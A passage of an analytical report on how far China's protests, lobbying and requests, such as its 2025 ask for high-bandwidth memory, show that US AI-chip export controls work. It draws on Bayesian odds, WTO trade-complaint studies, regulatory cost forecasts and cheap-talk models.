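# Reading a rival's lobbying and complaints as evidence about AI policy effects

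## What a complaint is supposed to prove

Governments that compete in technology often restrict what a rival may buy. Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced computer chips, especially those used to build and run artificial intelligence. China's government and firms have responded with protests, lobbying, restrictions of their own and, at times, claims of indifference. Politicians and analysts then treat these responses as evidence about the policy, taking protest to mean that it is working and indifference to mean that it has failed. This report calls the state that applies a restriction the *imposer*, and the state it wants to hamper, along with that state's firms, the *target*.

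### The embassy letters

The inference is plainest in a fight over a subsidy, not a restriction. In early November 2021, China's embassy in Washington wrote to a wide range of American executives, companies and business groups, explicitly asking them to oppose two bills. Martina describes the campaign in *Chinese embassy lobbies U.S. business to oppose China bills*, drawing on four people who knew of it and the text of one letter. The U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, which the Senate had passed in June, included money for semiconductor factories. The Eagle Act, a House bill, focused more narrowly on policy. The embassy wanted Congress to "delete negative provisions" and warned that a "China-free supply chain" would cost American companies sales in China. Its staff made similar points in meetings.

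American politicians almost at once used the letters to argue for the legislation. Todd Young, a Republican senator behind the Senate bill, said of Xi Jinping on 15 November, "He is scared – rightfully so", in a statement titled *Chinese Communist Party Lobbies Against Senator Young’s Endless Frontier Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2021). He added that the threats would only help the bill to pass.

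The following spring, the president and a cabinet secretary made the argument. Speaking at a missile plant in Alabama on 3 May 2022, Joe Biden called chip production a national security issue and gave that as one reason the Chinese Communist Party was lobbying against the bill (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the Security Assistance to Ukraine*, 2022). Eight days later, at a hearing covered by Shepardson (2022), a senator asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the lobbying campaign. "They know that this bill will enable us to outcompete them," she replied. Biden repeated the point in August when he signed the CHIPS and Science Act, saying "It's no wonder" that the party had lobbied American business against it (White House, *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 4346*, 2022).

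Raimondo's argument, set out in full, runs like this:

1. China's government opposes the bill.
2. It opposes the bill because it knows that the bill will let the United States outcompete China.
3. So the bill will let the United States outcompete China, and Congress should pass it.

The letters establish the first line. The conclusion depends on the word "know" in the second. People can't know something false, so a senator who grants that Chinese officials *know* the bill will work has already granted that it will. If the officials only fear or suspect that it will work, the conclusion doesn't follow. Beijing may have opposed the bills for other reasons, and it may have been wrong about what they would do.

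Beijing had other reasons to complain. The two bills took a hard line on human rights and trade as well as paying for factories, and the embassy objected to them as a whole. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China had "always resolutely opposed" such legislation. China's language changed little as the bill changed. According to DW's *Biden signs off on massive semiconductor bill*, Beijing called the United States "paranoid" in June 2021, and its embassy was complaining of a "Cold-War and zero-sum game mentality" in July 2022. One of Martina's sources thought the embassy mainly wanted companies to slow the bills down. Chinese officials may have feared the chip money in particular, but the letters would probably have gone out even if they hadn't.

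Even if embassy officials did fear the $52 billion that Congress was considering for chip manufacturing, they knew no better than Congress whether Intel's planned factories in Ohio would open on time or make chips at a price anyone would pay. A government can fear a policy that later disappoints the lawmakers who wrote it. The policy can also do the rival some harm and still be a poor use of the money.

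Raimondo and Biden did not rest the case for the bill on the lobbying, since they also talked about shortages, defence production and China's own spending. The campaign was still evidence that Beijing had noticed the bill and made a coordinated effort against it, one that carried some risk of backfiring. Some recipients worried that lobbying on similar issues might now put them in breach of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which obliges people acting for a foreign power to disclose the fact. The letters may therefore have silenced some of the firms the embassy hoped to recruit. How much weight such an effort deserves as evidence depends on how readily Beijing objects to measures that would do it no harm.

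### Three meanings of "bite"

People who cite a protest usually conclude that the policy "bites". The word covers at least three different claims.

A restriction bites in the *cost sense* when it imposes a burden on the target, such as higher prices, delays, or a year of engineers' time spent rewriting software for a different chip.

A policy has an effect in the *capability sense* if the target can do less than it otherwise could, or can do it only later. If a laboratory pays a smuggler double and receives the same chips on the same day, the policy has raised its costs without reducing its capability.

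A restriction bites in the *aim sense* when the imposer ends up closer to its own goal than it would have been without the restriction, even after the target has found substitutes and the imposer has borne its own losses. A target might lose three years but end up with a domestic industry that takes the imposer's customers. The restriction would then have bitten hard on capability for a while but failed in the aim sense.

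The aim sense matters most to a government deciding whether to keep a policy, but no one can apply it until the aim is named. The chip controls have several aims. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of Congress, lists restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, curbing its use of AI computing, slowing its use of civilian technology to modernise its military, and sustaining American leadership. These aims can conflict, because a chip sold to a Chinese laboratory earns money for an American firm but also gives the laboratory more computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, found that American policy sent mixed signals in January 2026, because Washington was reopening one route to its chips while Congress discussed closing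 another.

### Chips, memory and the rules

An *export control* is a rule that forbids selling an item abroad or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. How the bureau reviews licence applications matters as much as whether it requires a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", it rejects applications by default, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, it may approve them. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence.

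An *AI chip* is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Most descend from graphics processors. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and its main Chinese competitor is Huawei, whose series is called Ascend. An AI chip can work only as fast as it receives data, so manufacturers place *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) beside the processor. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. A chipmaker without HBM can still design a good AI processor but will struggle to supply it with data fast enough. *Remote access* means renting computing power on chips in another country, so the customer can use the chips without importing them.

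The main American controls on China began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia cut the speed of the link between its chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau restricted those too, and China "vigorously protested", according to the Associated Press's *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed another reduced chip, the H20. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, in effect a ban, but in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment.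 The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the rule that followed on 15 January 2026, which moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The latest step is the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain one.

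### One request, three senses

HBM is a good test of the three senses because Beijing has asked for access to it. After Washington approved the H20 in August 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about that chip and reportedly pressed Washington to relax the HBM controls instead, according to the September 2025 update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

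That request is good evidence that the HBM control imposes costs on China. A government can make only so many requests in a negotiation, and it would be odd to use one to ask for memory that Chinese firms could already buy freely. The request also fits the view of some experts that HBM is a key chokepoint for China's advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

The request is weaker evidence of an effect on capability. Whether a memory shortage limited the number of Ascend chips is a question about factory output, and a factory might have been running on stockpiled HBM while its government bargained for more.

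Beijing's 2025 request is no evidence of whether the control will achieve its aim. In one hypothetical future, Chinese memory makers fail for a decade and American firms keep their lead. In another, the control drives Chinese firms to make their own HBM by 2029, and they take customers from the Americans. Beijing would have made the same request in either case, because it needed memory in 2025. The second future is not far-fetched. When the Congressional Research Service wrote its update, Changxin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's HBM effort, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

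Evidence about the aim has to come from elsewhere, and it is messy. In an interview for Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, put the company's share of the Chinese market at about 95% before the controls. Huang had a financial interest in selling chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, down 44% on a year earlier, and a share of 34%. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Huawei витісняє Nvidia з китайського ринку чипів для ШІ* (2026), reports that Bernstein, another research firm, had Nvidia and Huawei at roughly 40% each in 2025 and forecast about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. IDC's half-year count and Bernstein's full-year forecast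 need not match, but 34% and 8% are far apart.

All of these figures suggest that the target has found substitutes and that an American company has lost sales. Beijing caused some of that loss, because it had begun steering buyers towards domestic chips by the time Trump allowed H200 sales. Market shares also don't measure how much computing power Chinese laboratories have in total. According to the same Ukrainian summary, the most advanced Chinese models still depend heavily on Nvidia chips for training. The record can look like a partial success to someone who cares most about keeping that computing power scarce, or a defeat to someone more concerned with American firms' hold on the market. The HBM request cannot settle which reading is right.

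### An order of work

An analyst judging a protest can avoid most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order. The embassy letters illustrate each step.

1. Fix the claim. Decide which policy is at issue, which sense of "bite", and over what period. Raimondo was making a claim in the aim sense about a bill that Congress had not yet passed.
2. Set a baseline. Find out how often the same government objects, including to measures that turned out to do nothing. A ministry that has "always resolutely opposed" a class of bills will oppose the next one too.
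3. Weigh the words. Look for anything specific that the speaker would not have written about some other bill. "Delete negative provisions" names no provision.
4. Grade the acts. Ask what the target did that cost it something, and whether it would have paid that price if the policy were harmless. Letters and meetings cost an embassy little.
5. Find the motive. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the complaint, or merely if they hear it. Delay in Congress would have been worth having whatever the chip money went on to achieve.
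6. Check independently, against evidence that the target cannot easily stage, such as shipments, prices and factory output. For the chip subsidies that would mean factories opened and chips sold, which nobody could count in May 2022.

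## How far a protest should move an estimate

Setting a baseline, weighing words and grading acts are all ways of comparing how likely the reaction would be if the restriction constrained the rival with how likely it would be if the restriction did not. Bayes' rule uses these two probabilities to revise the estimate.

### The arithmetic

The rule is easiest to use with odds. An estimate of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and an estimate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

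odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes an exercise in which analysts judged only this ratio, one item of evidence at a time, while a computer kept the running odds. An item with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, even if it looks dramatic.

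Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a new export control on China limits the country's AI capabilities. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.) China's Commerce Ministry then protests. She thinks a protest was 98% likely if the control limits capabilities and 90% likely if it doesn't, because the ministry protests against nearly everything. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, so her odds rise from 1 to 1.09 and her estimate rises from 50% to about 52%.

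The same calculation can be done with counts. If 100 controls are effective and 100 are not, and the ministry protests against 98 of the first group and 90 of the second, then 98 of the 188 protests, or 52%, concern effective controls.

Suppose Beijing does something rarer and offers a concession on another matter in exchange for Washington dropping the control. She puts the chance of that at 40% if the control bites and 10% if it doesn't. The ratio is 4, so her estimate rises from 50% to 80%. Although a concession isn't very likely even if the control bites, it moves her estimate by 30 points, while the protest moved it by 2. If she had started at 20%, the protest would have taken her to 21% and the concession to 50%.

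People who cite a protest as proof usually consider only whether Beijing would protest if the control hurt, which it obviously would. The estimate depends far more on how often Beijing protests harmless measures. If that rate were 70% instead of 90%, the protest would put the probability that the control hurt at 58%. At a rate of 50% the probability would be 66%, and at 25% it would be about 80%.

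On the same numbers, silence would be much better evidence than protest. If the ministry protests against 98% of effective controls and 90% of the others, it stays silent on 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and would lower her estimate from 50% to about 17%. But this result depends on the difference between two small probabilities, and anything that keeps a ministry quiet about every measure, such as a trade truce, would push the ratio back towards 1.

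### What Chinese ministries usually say

Chinese ministries have left a long record from which to estimate how readily they protest. The first American chip controls came out on Friday 7 October 2022. The next day, AP reported, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and predicted that the policy would "isolate and backfire" on the United States. On Monday the Commerce Ministry issued an online statement about the chip rules and the 31 Chinese organisations that Washington had just added to its "unverified list", which means extra procedures for exporters. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reports that the ministry strongly opposed both measures but welcomed the removal of nine other names from the list. In these reports, neither ministry threatened to retaliate.

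The day after Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying", and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). Fortune noted that the ministry didn't say what the measures would be.

Washington announced its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and again the ministry answered the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports the familiar charges about national security, export controls, market rules and supply chains. This time the ministry also accused Washington of departing from a consensus between the two heads of state, and said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its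 own way. The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The table sets these three Commerce Ministry statements beside a fourth, from June 2026.

| Date of statement | American measure | Days after the measure | Opposition | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
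| 10 October 2022 | First chip controls | 3 | "strongly opposes" | None reported |
| 18 October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | 1 | "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" | "Necessary measures" |
| 4 June 2026 | Guidance on an existing licence rule | 4 | "always opposed" | None |
| 17 November 2026 | Rule on remote access | 1 | "strongly dissatisfied", "firmly opposes" | Countermeasures if Washington persists |

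All four statements accuse Washington of harming the international economic and trade order and the stability of supply chains. None names a chip or a Chinese firm, or says how much computing power China has lost. In 2023 the ministry said more about American chip companies, describing their losses as heavy.

Beijing's threats have grown sharper since 2022, but not in step with the harm expected from the rules. The rule that started the controls drew no threat. If threats tracked harm, it should have drawn one at least as sharp as the threat against the rule that later amended it. The sharper threats may have more to do with Beijing's growing readiness to retaliate than with how much each rule hurts.

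Such comparisons require the Chinese text, because translation can create or hide differences. One English version translates 一贯反对, the ministry's description of its position in June 2026, as "always opposed", and another translates it as "consistently opposed". The change in the threat is real, however, because the Chinese reply, in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), uses 反制措施, which means "countermeasures" and not just "measures".

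### A protest against a clarification

The June statement is the most useful of the four, because the measure behind it changed so little. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or Macau, even if the chips go to a third country. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing had "lashed out", while trade lawyers and people in the industry expected much less fallout than the rhetoric suggested.

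Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) gives the lawyers' reasons. The licence requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the bureau moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce that regulation, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. In its guidance, the bureau said that it did. Data centres that had received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

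The guidance's one change was to let the bureau pursue exporters who didn't know their chips were bound for such a company. Previously, an exporter broke the rule only by shipping them knowingly. Some Chinese firms may also have used the year of doubt to buy chips abroad, in which case an official answer would have hurt them. So the June 2026 guidance is not a perfect example of a harmless measure, but it comes close, and the ministry still accused Washington of "severely" harming Chinese companies.

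The protest was strongly worded, but the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) spokesperson, He Yongqian, made it in reply to a question at a regular briefing, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). She also took questions there on American tariffs over forced labour and on Australian beef, and she described a planned arrangement for mutual tariff cuts as a correct step by Washington (Huang and Xie, *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*, 2026). The ministry evidently distinguishes between American measures. It objects to nearly all the restrictions, but not in the same form.

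The same stock phrases appear in disputes outside chip policy. MOFCOM (2026) accused the American telecoms regulator of overstretching national security after it adopted measures against some testing bodies and telecoms service providers. MOFCOM had made the same charge in October 2025 about additions to the Entity List. According to Global Times, the Foreign Ministry made it again in October 2026, when the US government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. China can protest even when the US softens its position. In May 2025 the bureau reworded a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American rules, and CGTN (2025) reported MOFCOM's reply that the substance had not changed.

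This evidence doesn't give an exact rate, because a search for protests misses the measures Beijing didn't protest. To estimate the 90% properly, an analyst would have to list the American measures of a year or two, look up Beijing's reaction to each, and sort the measures into harmful and harmless without using the reactions. The record does rule out a low rate, since the replies of May 2025 and June 2026 would be very hard to explain if Beijing protested only harmful measures.

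### Departures from the baseline

If the usual protest should move an estimate by 2 points, a reaction is informative mainly in how it differs from the usual one. Four features are worth checking.

A rival's statement the day after a new rule is routine, so it should move an estimate less than one made before the rule is public, or weeks later when no reporter has asked.

The speaker's rank matters. Spokespeople delivered all the statements above, so a minister or Xi Jinping raising a particular rule in person would be a departure. The November statement mentions the two leaders' consensus, but it also came from a spokesperson, and Donald Trump was about to attend a summit in Shenzhen. Such a reminder is useful before a summit whatever effect the rule has.

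Specificity: Beijing's request in 2025 for access to high-bandwidth memory named a product. "Stability of supply chains" fits any restriction at all.

In the same month as its mild reply about chip guidance, Beijing did act on another matter. After Washington added Chinese firms to a list of "Chinese military companies", the ministry put 10 American entities on its export restriction list, and China took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement, as MOFCOM (2026) explained on 25 June. The difference between the two responses is some evidence of Beijing's priorities, or of which dispute it thought worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that either American measure reduced what Chinese firms can do.

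The threat of countermeasures in November 2026 is also a departure from routine protest. An analyst might judge such a threat 60% likely if the rule has a real effect and 40% likely if it doesn't. Those illustrative figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 50% estimate that the rule has a real effect to 60%. That is a larger shift than boilerplate complaints justify, but much smaller than headlines about the threat would suggest.

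### Why ten statements are not ten pieces of evidence

The CIA's procedure takes the odds left by one piece of evidence as the starting point for the next, so an analyst can mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. If ten nearly worthless protests repeated the same information, each with a ratio of 1.09, and she multiplied the ratios together, the product would be about 2.4 and her estimate would rise from 50% to 70%. The error grows faster with stronger evidence. Counting one item with a ratio of 4 twice gives 16, which would raise a 50% estimate to 94% instead of 80%.

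Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each statement is as informative after the others as it would be alone, which isn't true of statements from one ministry. Once officials have decided on a line, spokespeople will repeat it whenever a reporter asks, whether or not the control is having an effect. Each later statement is therefore equally likely either way, so its ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 52%.

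Repeated statements can make one protest look like several. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Foreign Ministries made nearly the same accusations, and both appealed to earlier understandings with Washington. State media and business papers in two languages carried the remarks, so a search would return a dozen headlines for what was, as far as anyone outside can tell, one government position. A second statement adds evidence only if it includes something the first gave no reason to expect, such as a new demand or a date, or if it comes from a ministry that normally stays out of trade disputes.

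### Complaints at the World Trade Organization

Economists have checked complaints against measured harm in international trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can object in a committee to one another's rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. The WTO keeps a database of these objections, called *specific trade concerns*, which records who complained, against whom, about which products and when. In *Product standards and margins of trade*, Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2015) used the complaints to identify standards that exporters see as barriers, then looked for harm to French firms' trade.

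*Product Standards and Margins of Trade* (2013), a working paper by Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues, matches 80 concerns that the European Union raised between 1996 and 2005 with French customs records by firm, product and destination outside the EU. One concern was about Australia's ban on Roquefort. Another was about American rules for refrigerating and labelling eggs, which exempted producers with 3,000 hens or fewer. The paper then compares exports where an EU concern was still open with exports where there was none, allowing for tariffs and for fluctuations in each country and sector.

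The complaints did point to harm. While a concern was open, French firms were about two percentage points less likely to export the product to that market, and firms already there were more likely to leave. The median firm's exports fell in value by about 22%, but that figure depends on the model, since a simple average over all firms showed no clear fall. Large exporters suffered less, perhaps because they could shift resources from other markets and pick up customers whom smaller rivals had left.

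The researchers suspect that governments save complaints for markets that matter, because raising a concern takes effort. Measures by the EU, the United States, India, China and Japan accounted for 40% of the products under complaint, and few complaints concerned small economies. Trade might also lead to complaints, since a country might impose a strict standard because French cheese was selling too well there. The researchers tried lagging the complaints by a year and predicting them from complaints by countries outside the EU. The effect on whether firms exported at all remained. The fall in export value shrank to between 16% and 18% in the version that used other countries' complaints, and it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

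The study shows that standards under complaint do harm on average. It doesn't show how often governments complain about harmless standards, and the likelihood ratio depends on that rate. Some of the concerns were only requests for information, and governments sometimes object to drafts that haven't taken effect.

### Forecasts of what a regulation will cost

Companies facing a new environmental or safety rule often predict that it will ruin them, and the rule usually goes ahead, so their predictions can be checked. The best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers the regulators' own forecasts, although people often cite it as evidence about industry's. Of 28 rules, regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of 3. Their forecasts of the cost of each unit of pollution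 avoided were much better, and for the two main American agencies, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

Total costs often came in below the estimates because the rule achieved less than planned. An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), cites an American standard for coke ovens on which industry spent far less than expected, mainly because many plants didn't comply.

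The 1999 paper left out industry's forecasts because firms have a motive to exaggerate. Its passing remarks about such forecasts point the same way, but less precisely. A consultancy's 1980 study found that the Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of spending on pollution control ranged from 26% below the outcome to 156% above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Before the United States made power stations cut sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, industry put the cost at up to $1,500 a ton. By 1999, permits to emit a ton were trading at about $150. Part of that difference was due to cheaper rail freight, which made low-sulphur coal easier to buy, rather than to the regulation.

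ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues from a set of such cases in *Cry wolf* (2015) that trade associations systematically inflate their cost estimates. The group chose its cases to make that argument. Ecologic's *Literature survey ex-post costs* found few cases where actual costs exceeded the forecast, and noted that companies often leave innovation out of their estimates.

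Exaggeration is only one reason for the gap. Engineers found better methods once they had to look. When American officials first estimated the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting gases in 1986, no commercial process existed for making the refrigerant that most new car air conditioners would use a few years later. Agencies also soften rules between proposal and final text, often without revising the estimate, and some estimates are meant as upper limits.

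A delay can make a reasonable cost forecast look like crying wolf. If an industry protests that a rule would bankrupt it and wins a two-year postponement, its engineers may use the time to find a cheaper method. When the rule then takes effect at little cost, people may conclude that the industry was lying, even though its forecast may have been about right for a rule that started at once. Harrington and colleagues think this happens, though they also mention an American programme of vehicle inspections that started years late and still cost more than forecast.

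### What carries over to a protest by a state

The WTO evidence supports giving some weight to complaints that are specific and that governments make sparingly. The EU raised 80 concerns in ten years, each about named products and a named rule. Beijing's request for high-bandwidth memory is much more like those concerns than Beijing's replies to reporters are.

The main lesson that carries over from the research on regulation is that a protest can be accurate when a government makes it and out of date two years later, after firms have found substitutes. A forecast of lasting damage to Chinese AI, whether from a Chinese official or from an American who wants to keep the controls, deserves the same discount as an industry's forecast of its own ruin. There is no standard discount, though, and a ten-to-one gap for sulphur dioxide is no reason to divide every complaint by ten. The coke ovens also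 have a counterpart in smuggling. If a chip control does little harm to Chinese laboratories because they get round it, that is a bad result for the government that imposed it.

Two differences limit the comparison. Industry forecasts come in dollars, so someone can score them later. The ministries' statements contain no figure to score.

The other difference is what the listener wants. A government that sets a food standard or a pollution limit usually doesn't want to hurt the firms that must meet it, so proof of harm is a reason for it to relent, and firms have good reason to offer that proof. The US government wants its chip controls to hold back Chinese AI, so a Chinese official who proved that a control was doing so would give it a reason to keep the control.

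## When words alone carry information

Official protests are mostly *cheap talk*, the economists' term for messages that are free to send, can't be checked and don't commit anyone to anything. Cheap talk often works, as when two friends arrange by phone to meet, because neither gains by misleading the other. It works less well when the *speaker*, who knows something, and the *listener*, who must decide what to believe, want different things. Beijing and Washington want very different things from a chip control, and economists have worked out how much a listener can learn in such cases.

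### One speaker, one question

Most of this work starts from the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker privately observes a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that matters to both. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own part. In every equilibrium of this model, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

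Suppose a government is deciding how much relief to give a close ally whose firms have suffered from one of the government's rules. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government (the listener) wants the relief to equal the harm, and its loss is the square of any gap between the two. The ally (the speaker) wants the relief to equal the harm plus a bias, *b*, and its loss is the square of any gap from that amount. Both sides know *b*.

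Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the listener believed every number she heard, a speaker whose harm was 0.3 would report 0.4. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would learn to add 0.2, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Two vaguer messages can still carry information: "mild" for harm below 0.3 and "serious" for harm above it. She responds to "mild" with relief of 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "serious" with 0.65. A speaker whose harm is 0.2 wants relief of 0.3. "Mild" gives him 0.15 too little and "serious" would give him 0.35 too much, so he truthfully says "mild". A speaker whose harm is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so he doesn't care which he gets.

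That indifference at the boundary fixes the number of possible messages. If the range below a boundary has width *w* and the range above it has width *v*, the midpoint between the listener's two responses lies (*v* − *w*)/4 above the boundary. It must lie exactly *b* above it, so each range is wider than the one below by 4*b*. With *N* ranges the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, where *w* is now the narrowest, and they must add up to 1. So *N* messages are possible only if

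2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the speaker can use at most two. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. At 0.25, the left side reaches 1 with two messages, so the listener learns nothing when the bias is 0.25 or more.

When *b* is 0.1, even two crude messages cut the listener's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. But the formula only sets an upper limit. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the speaker's words have no connection to the facts, so the listener ignores them.

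A target that wants a control lifted whatever its effect is much harder to learn from than the ally. It would say whatever brings full relief, however much or little the control hurts it. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the complaint, which has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Even if the control is crippling the target, the target has no credible way to say so. If Beijing would rather hide the harm from a government that wants to cause it, it will deny harm whatever the truth, and its denial is equally uninformative.

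The ratio of 1.09 for a routine ministry protest was a guess based on past statements. The model gives a reason to expect a ratio that close to 1.

### Ranking two harms

A speaker whose wishes don't depend on the facts can still inform a listener if there are two issues to discuss. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that such a speaker can always make credible *comparative statements*, which rank the issues instead of claiming that each is grave.

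A rival's ranking of two policies can be informative even when the rival wants to exaggerate the harm from both. Suppose Washington restricts exports of memory and chipmaking tools to China, and the harm from each control is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Chinese officials want an American analyst to rate both harms as high as possible. Before they speak, her best estimate of each is 1/2. If they say the memory control is worse and she believes them, her estimates become 2/3 for memory and 1/3 for tools, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3. If they say the tools control is worse, the estimates swap. The total is 1 either way, so officials who care equally about both gain nothing by lying, and she can take the ranking as honest. The same holds if they want both estimates as low as possible.

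In this example, the statement that memory is worse raises the chance that the memory control's harm is in the upper half of the scale. The chance rises from 50% to 75%, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

The estimates add up to 1 before and after the officials speak, so the analyst has learned nothing about the total harm from the two controls. The officials could truthfully rank memory first whether the harms were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. If she believes the two harms rise and fall together, a ranking will barely change either estimate.

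The example also assumed that the officials care equally about both controls. Suppose they care four times as much about Washington's estimate for memory. On the simple ranking, naming memory is worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to them and naming tools is worth only 2, so they would always name memory. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem guarantees that some other way of dividing the possibilities between the two messages makes them equally attractive. Here, naming memory would raise the memory estimate only from 0.50 to 0.56 and lower the tools estimate to 0.26, while naming tools would raise the tools estimate to 0.74 and lower the memory estimate to 0.44, so both messages are worth 2.5. An analyst who hears "memory" mainly learns that the tools control is mild. The chance that the memory control's harm is in the upper half rises only to 59%, not the 75% it reaches under the simple ranking, and the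 likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.4. If the officials had named tools, the chance that the tools control's harm was in the upper half would have risen to 91%.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good. The lawmaker starts out undecided between them and won't pass a reform unless she is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank values the second reform at 2, the first at 1 and no reform at 0. If she always followed its advice, it would always recommend the second reform.

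In one equilibrium, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when it isn't. When the lawmaker hears "the second", she is 75% sure that reform is the good one and passes it half the time. When she hears "the first", she is certain the first is good and passes it. Either recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it has no reason to cheat. A speaker with a known favourite can keep some credibility if his recommendations for it are less reliable, and a recommendation against it is much more useful to the listener.

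The listener has to know what the speaker wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that comparative talk can still carry information when there is a small chance that the speaker's wishes differ from what the listener expects, or when there are more issues than possible kinds of speaker. They leave open what happens when the listener is more uncertain than that. An analyst listening to Beijing may well be more uncertain, since she has to guess how officials weigh memory against other goods. In the example above, the ratio is 3 or 1.4 depending on that guess.

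According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a speaker who could stay silent benefits from giving a ranking when he prefers one extreme estimate to two middling ones. In their example, a seller has two products and a customer who may leave without buying. Saying honestly which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Beijing would be in the seller's position if it expected Washington to give up at most one control.

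### Asking for one thing and dropping another

In a negotiation, the listener has her own interests and may refuse. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) studies two states that disagree on two issues. One state says which issues it would fight over, the other decides what to concede, and the first then chooses between peace and war. Trager also allows a milder reading, better suited to trade talks, in which the first state accepts or rejects a deal.

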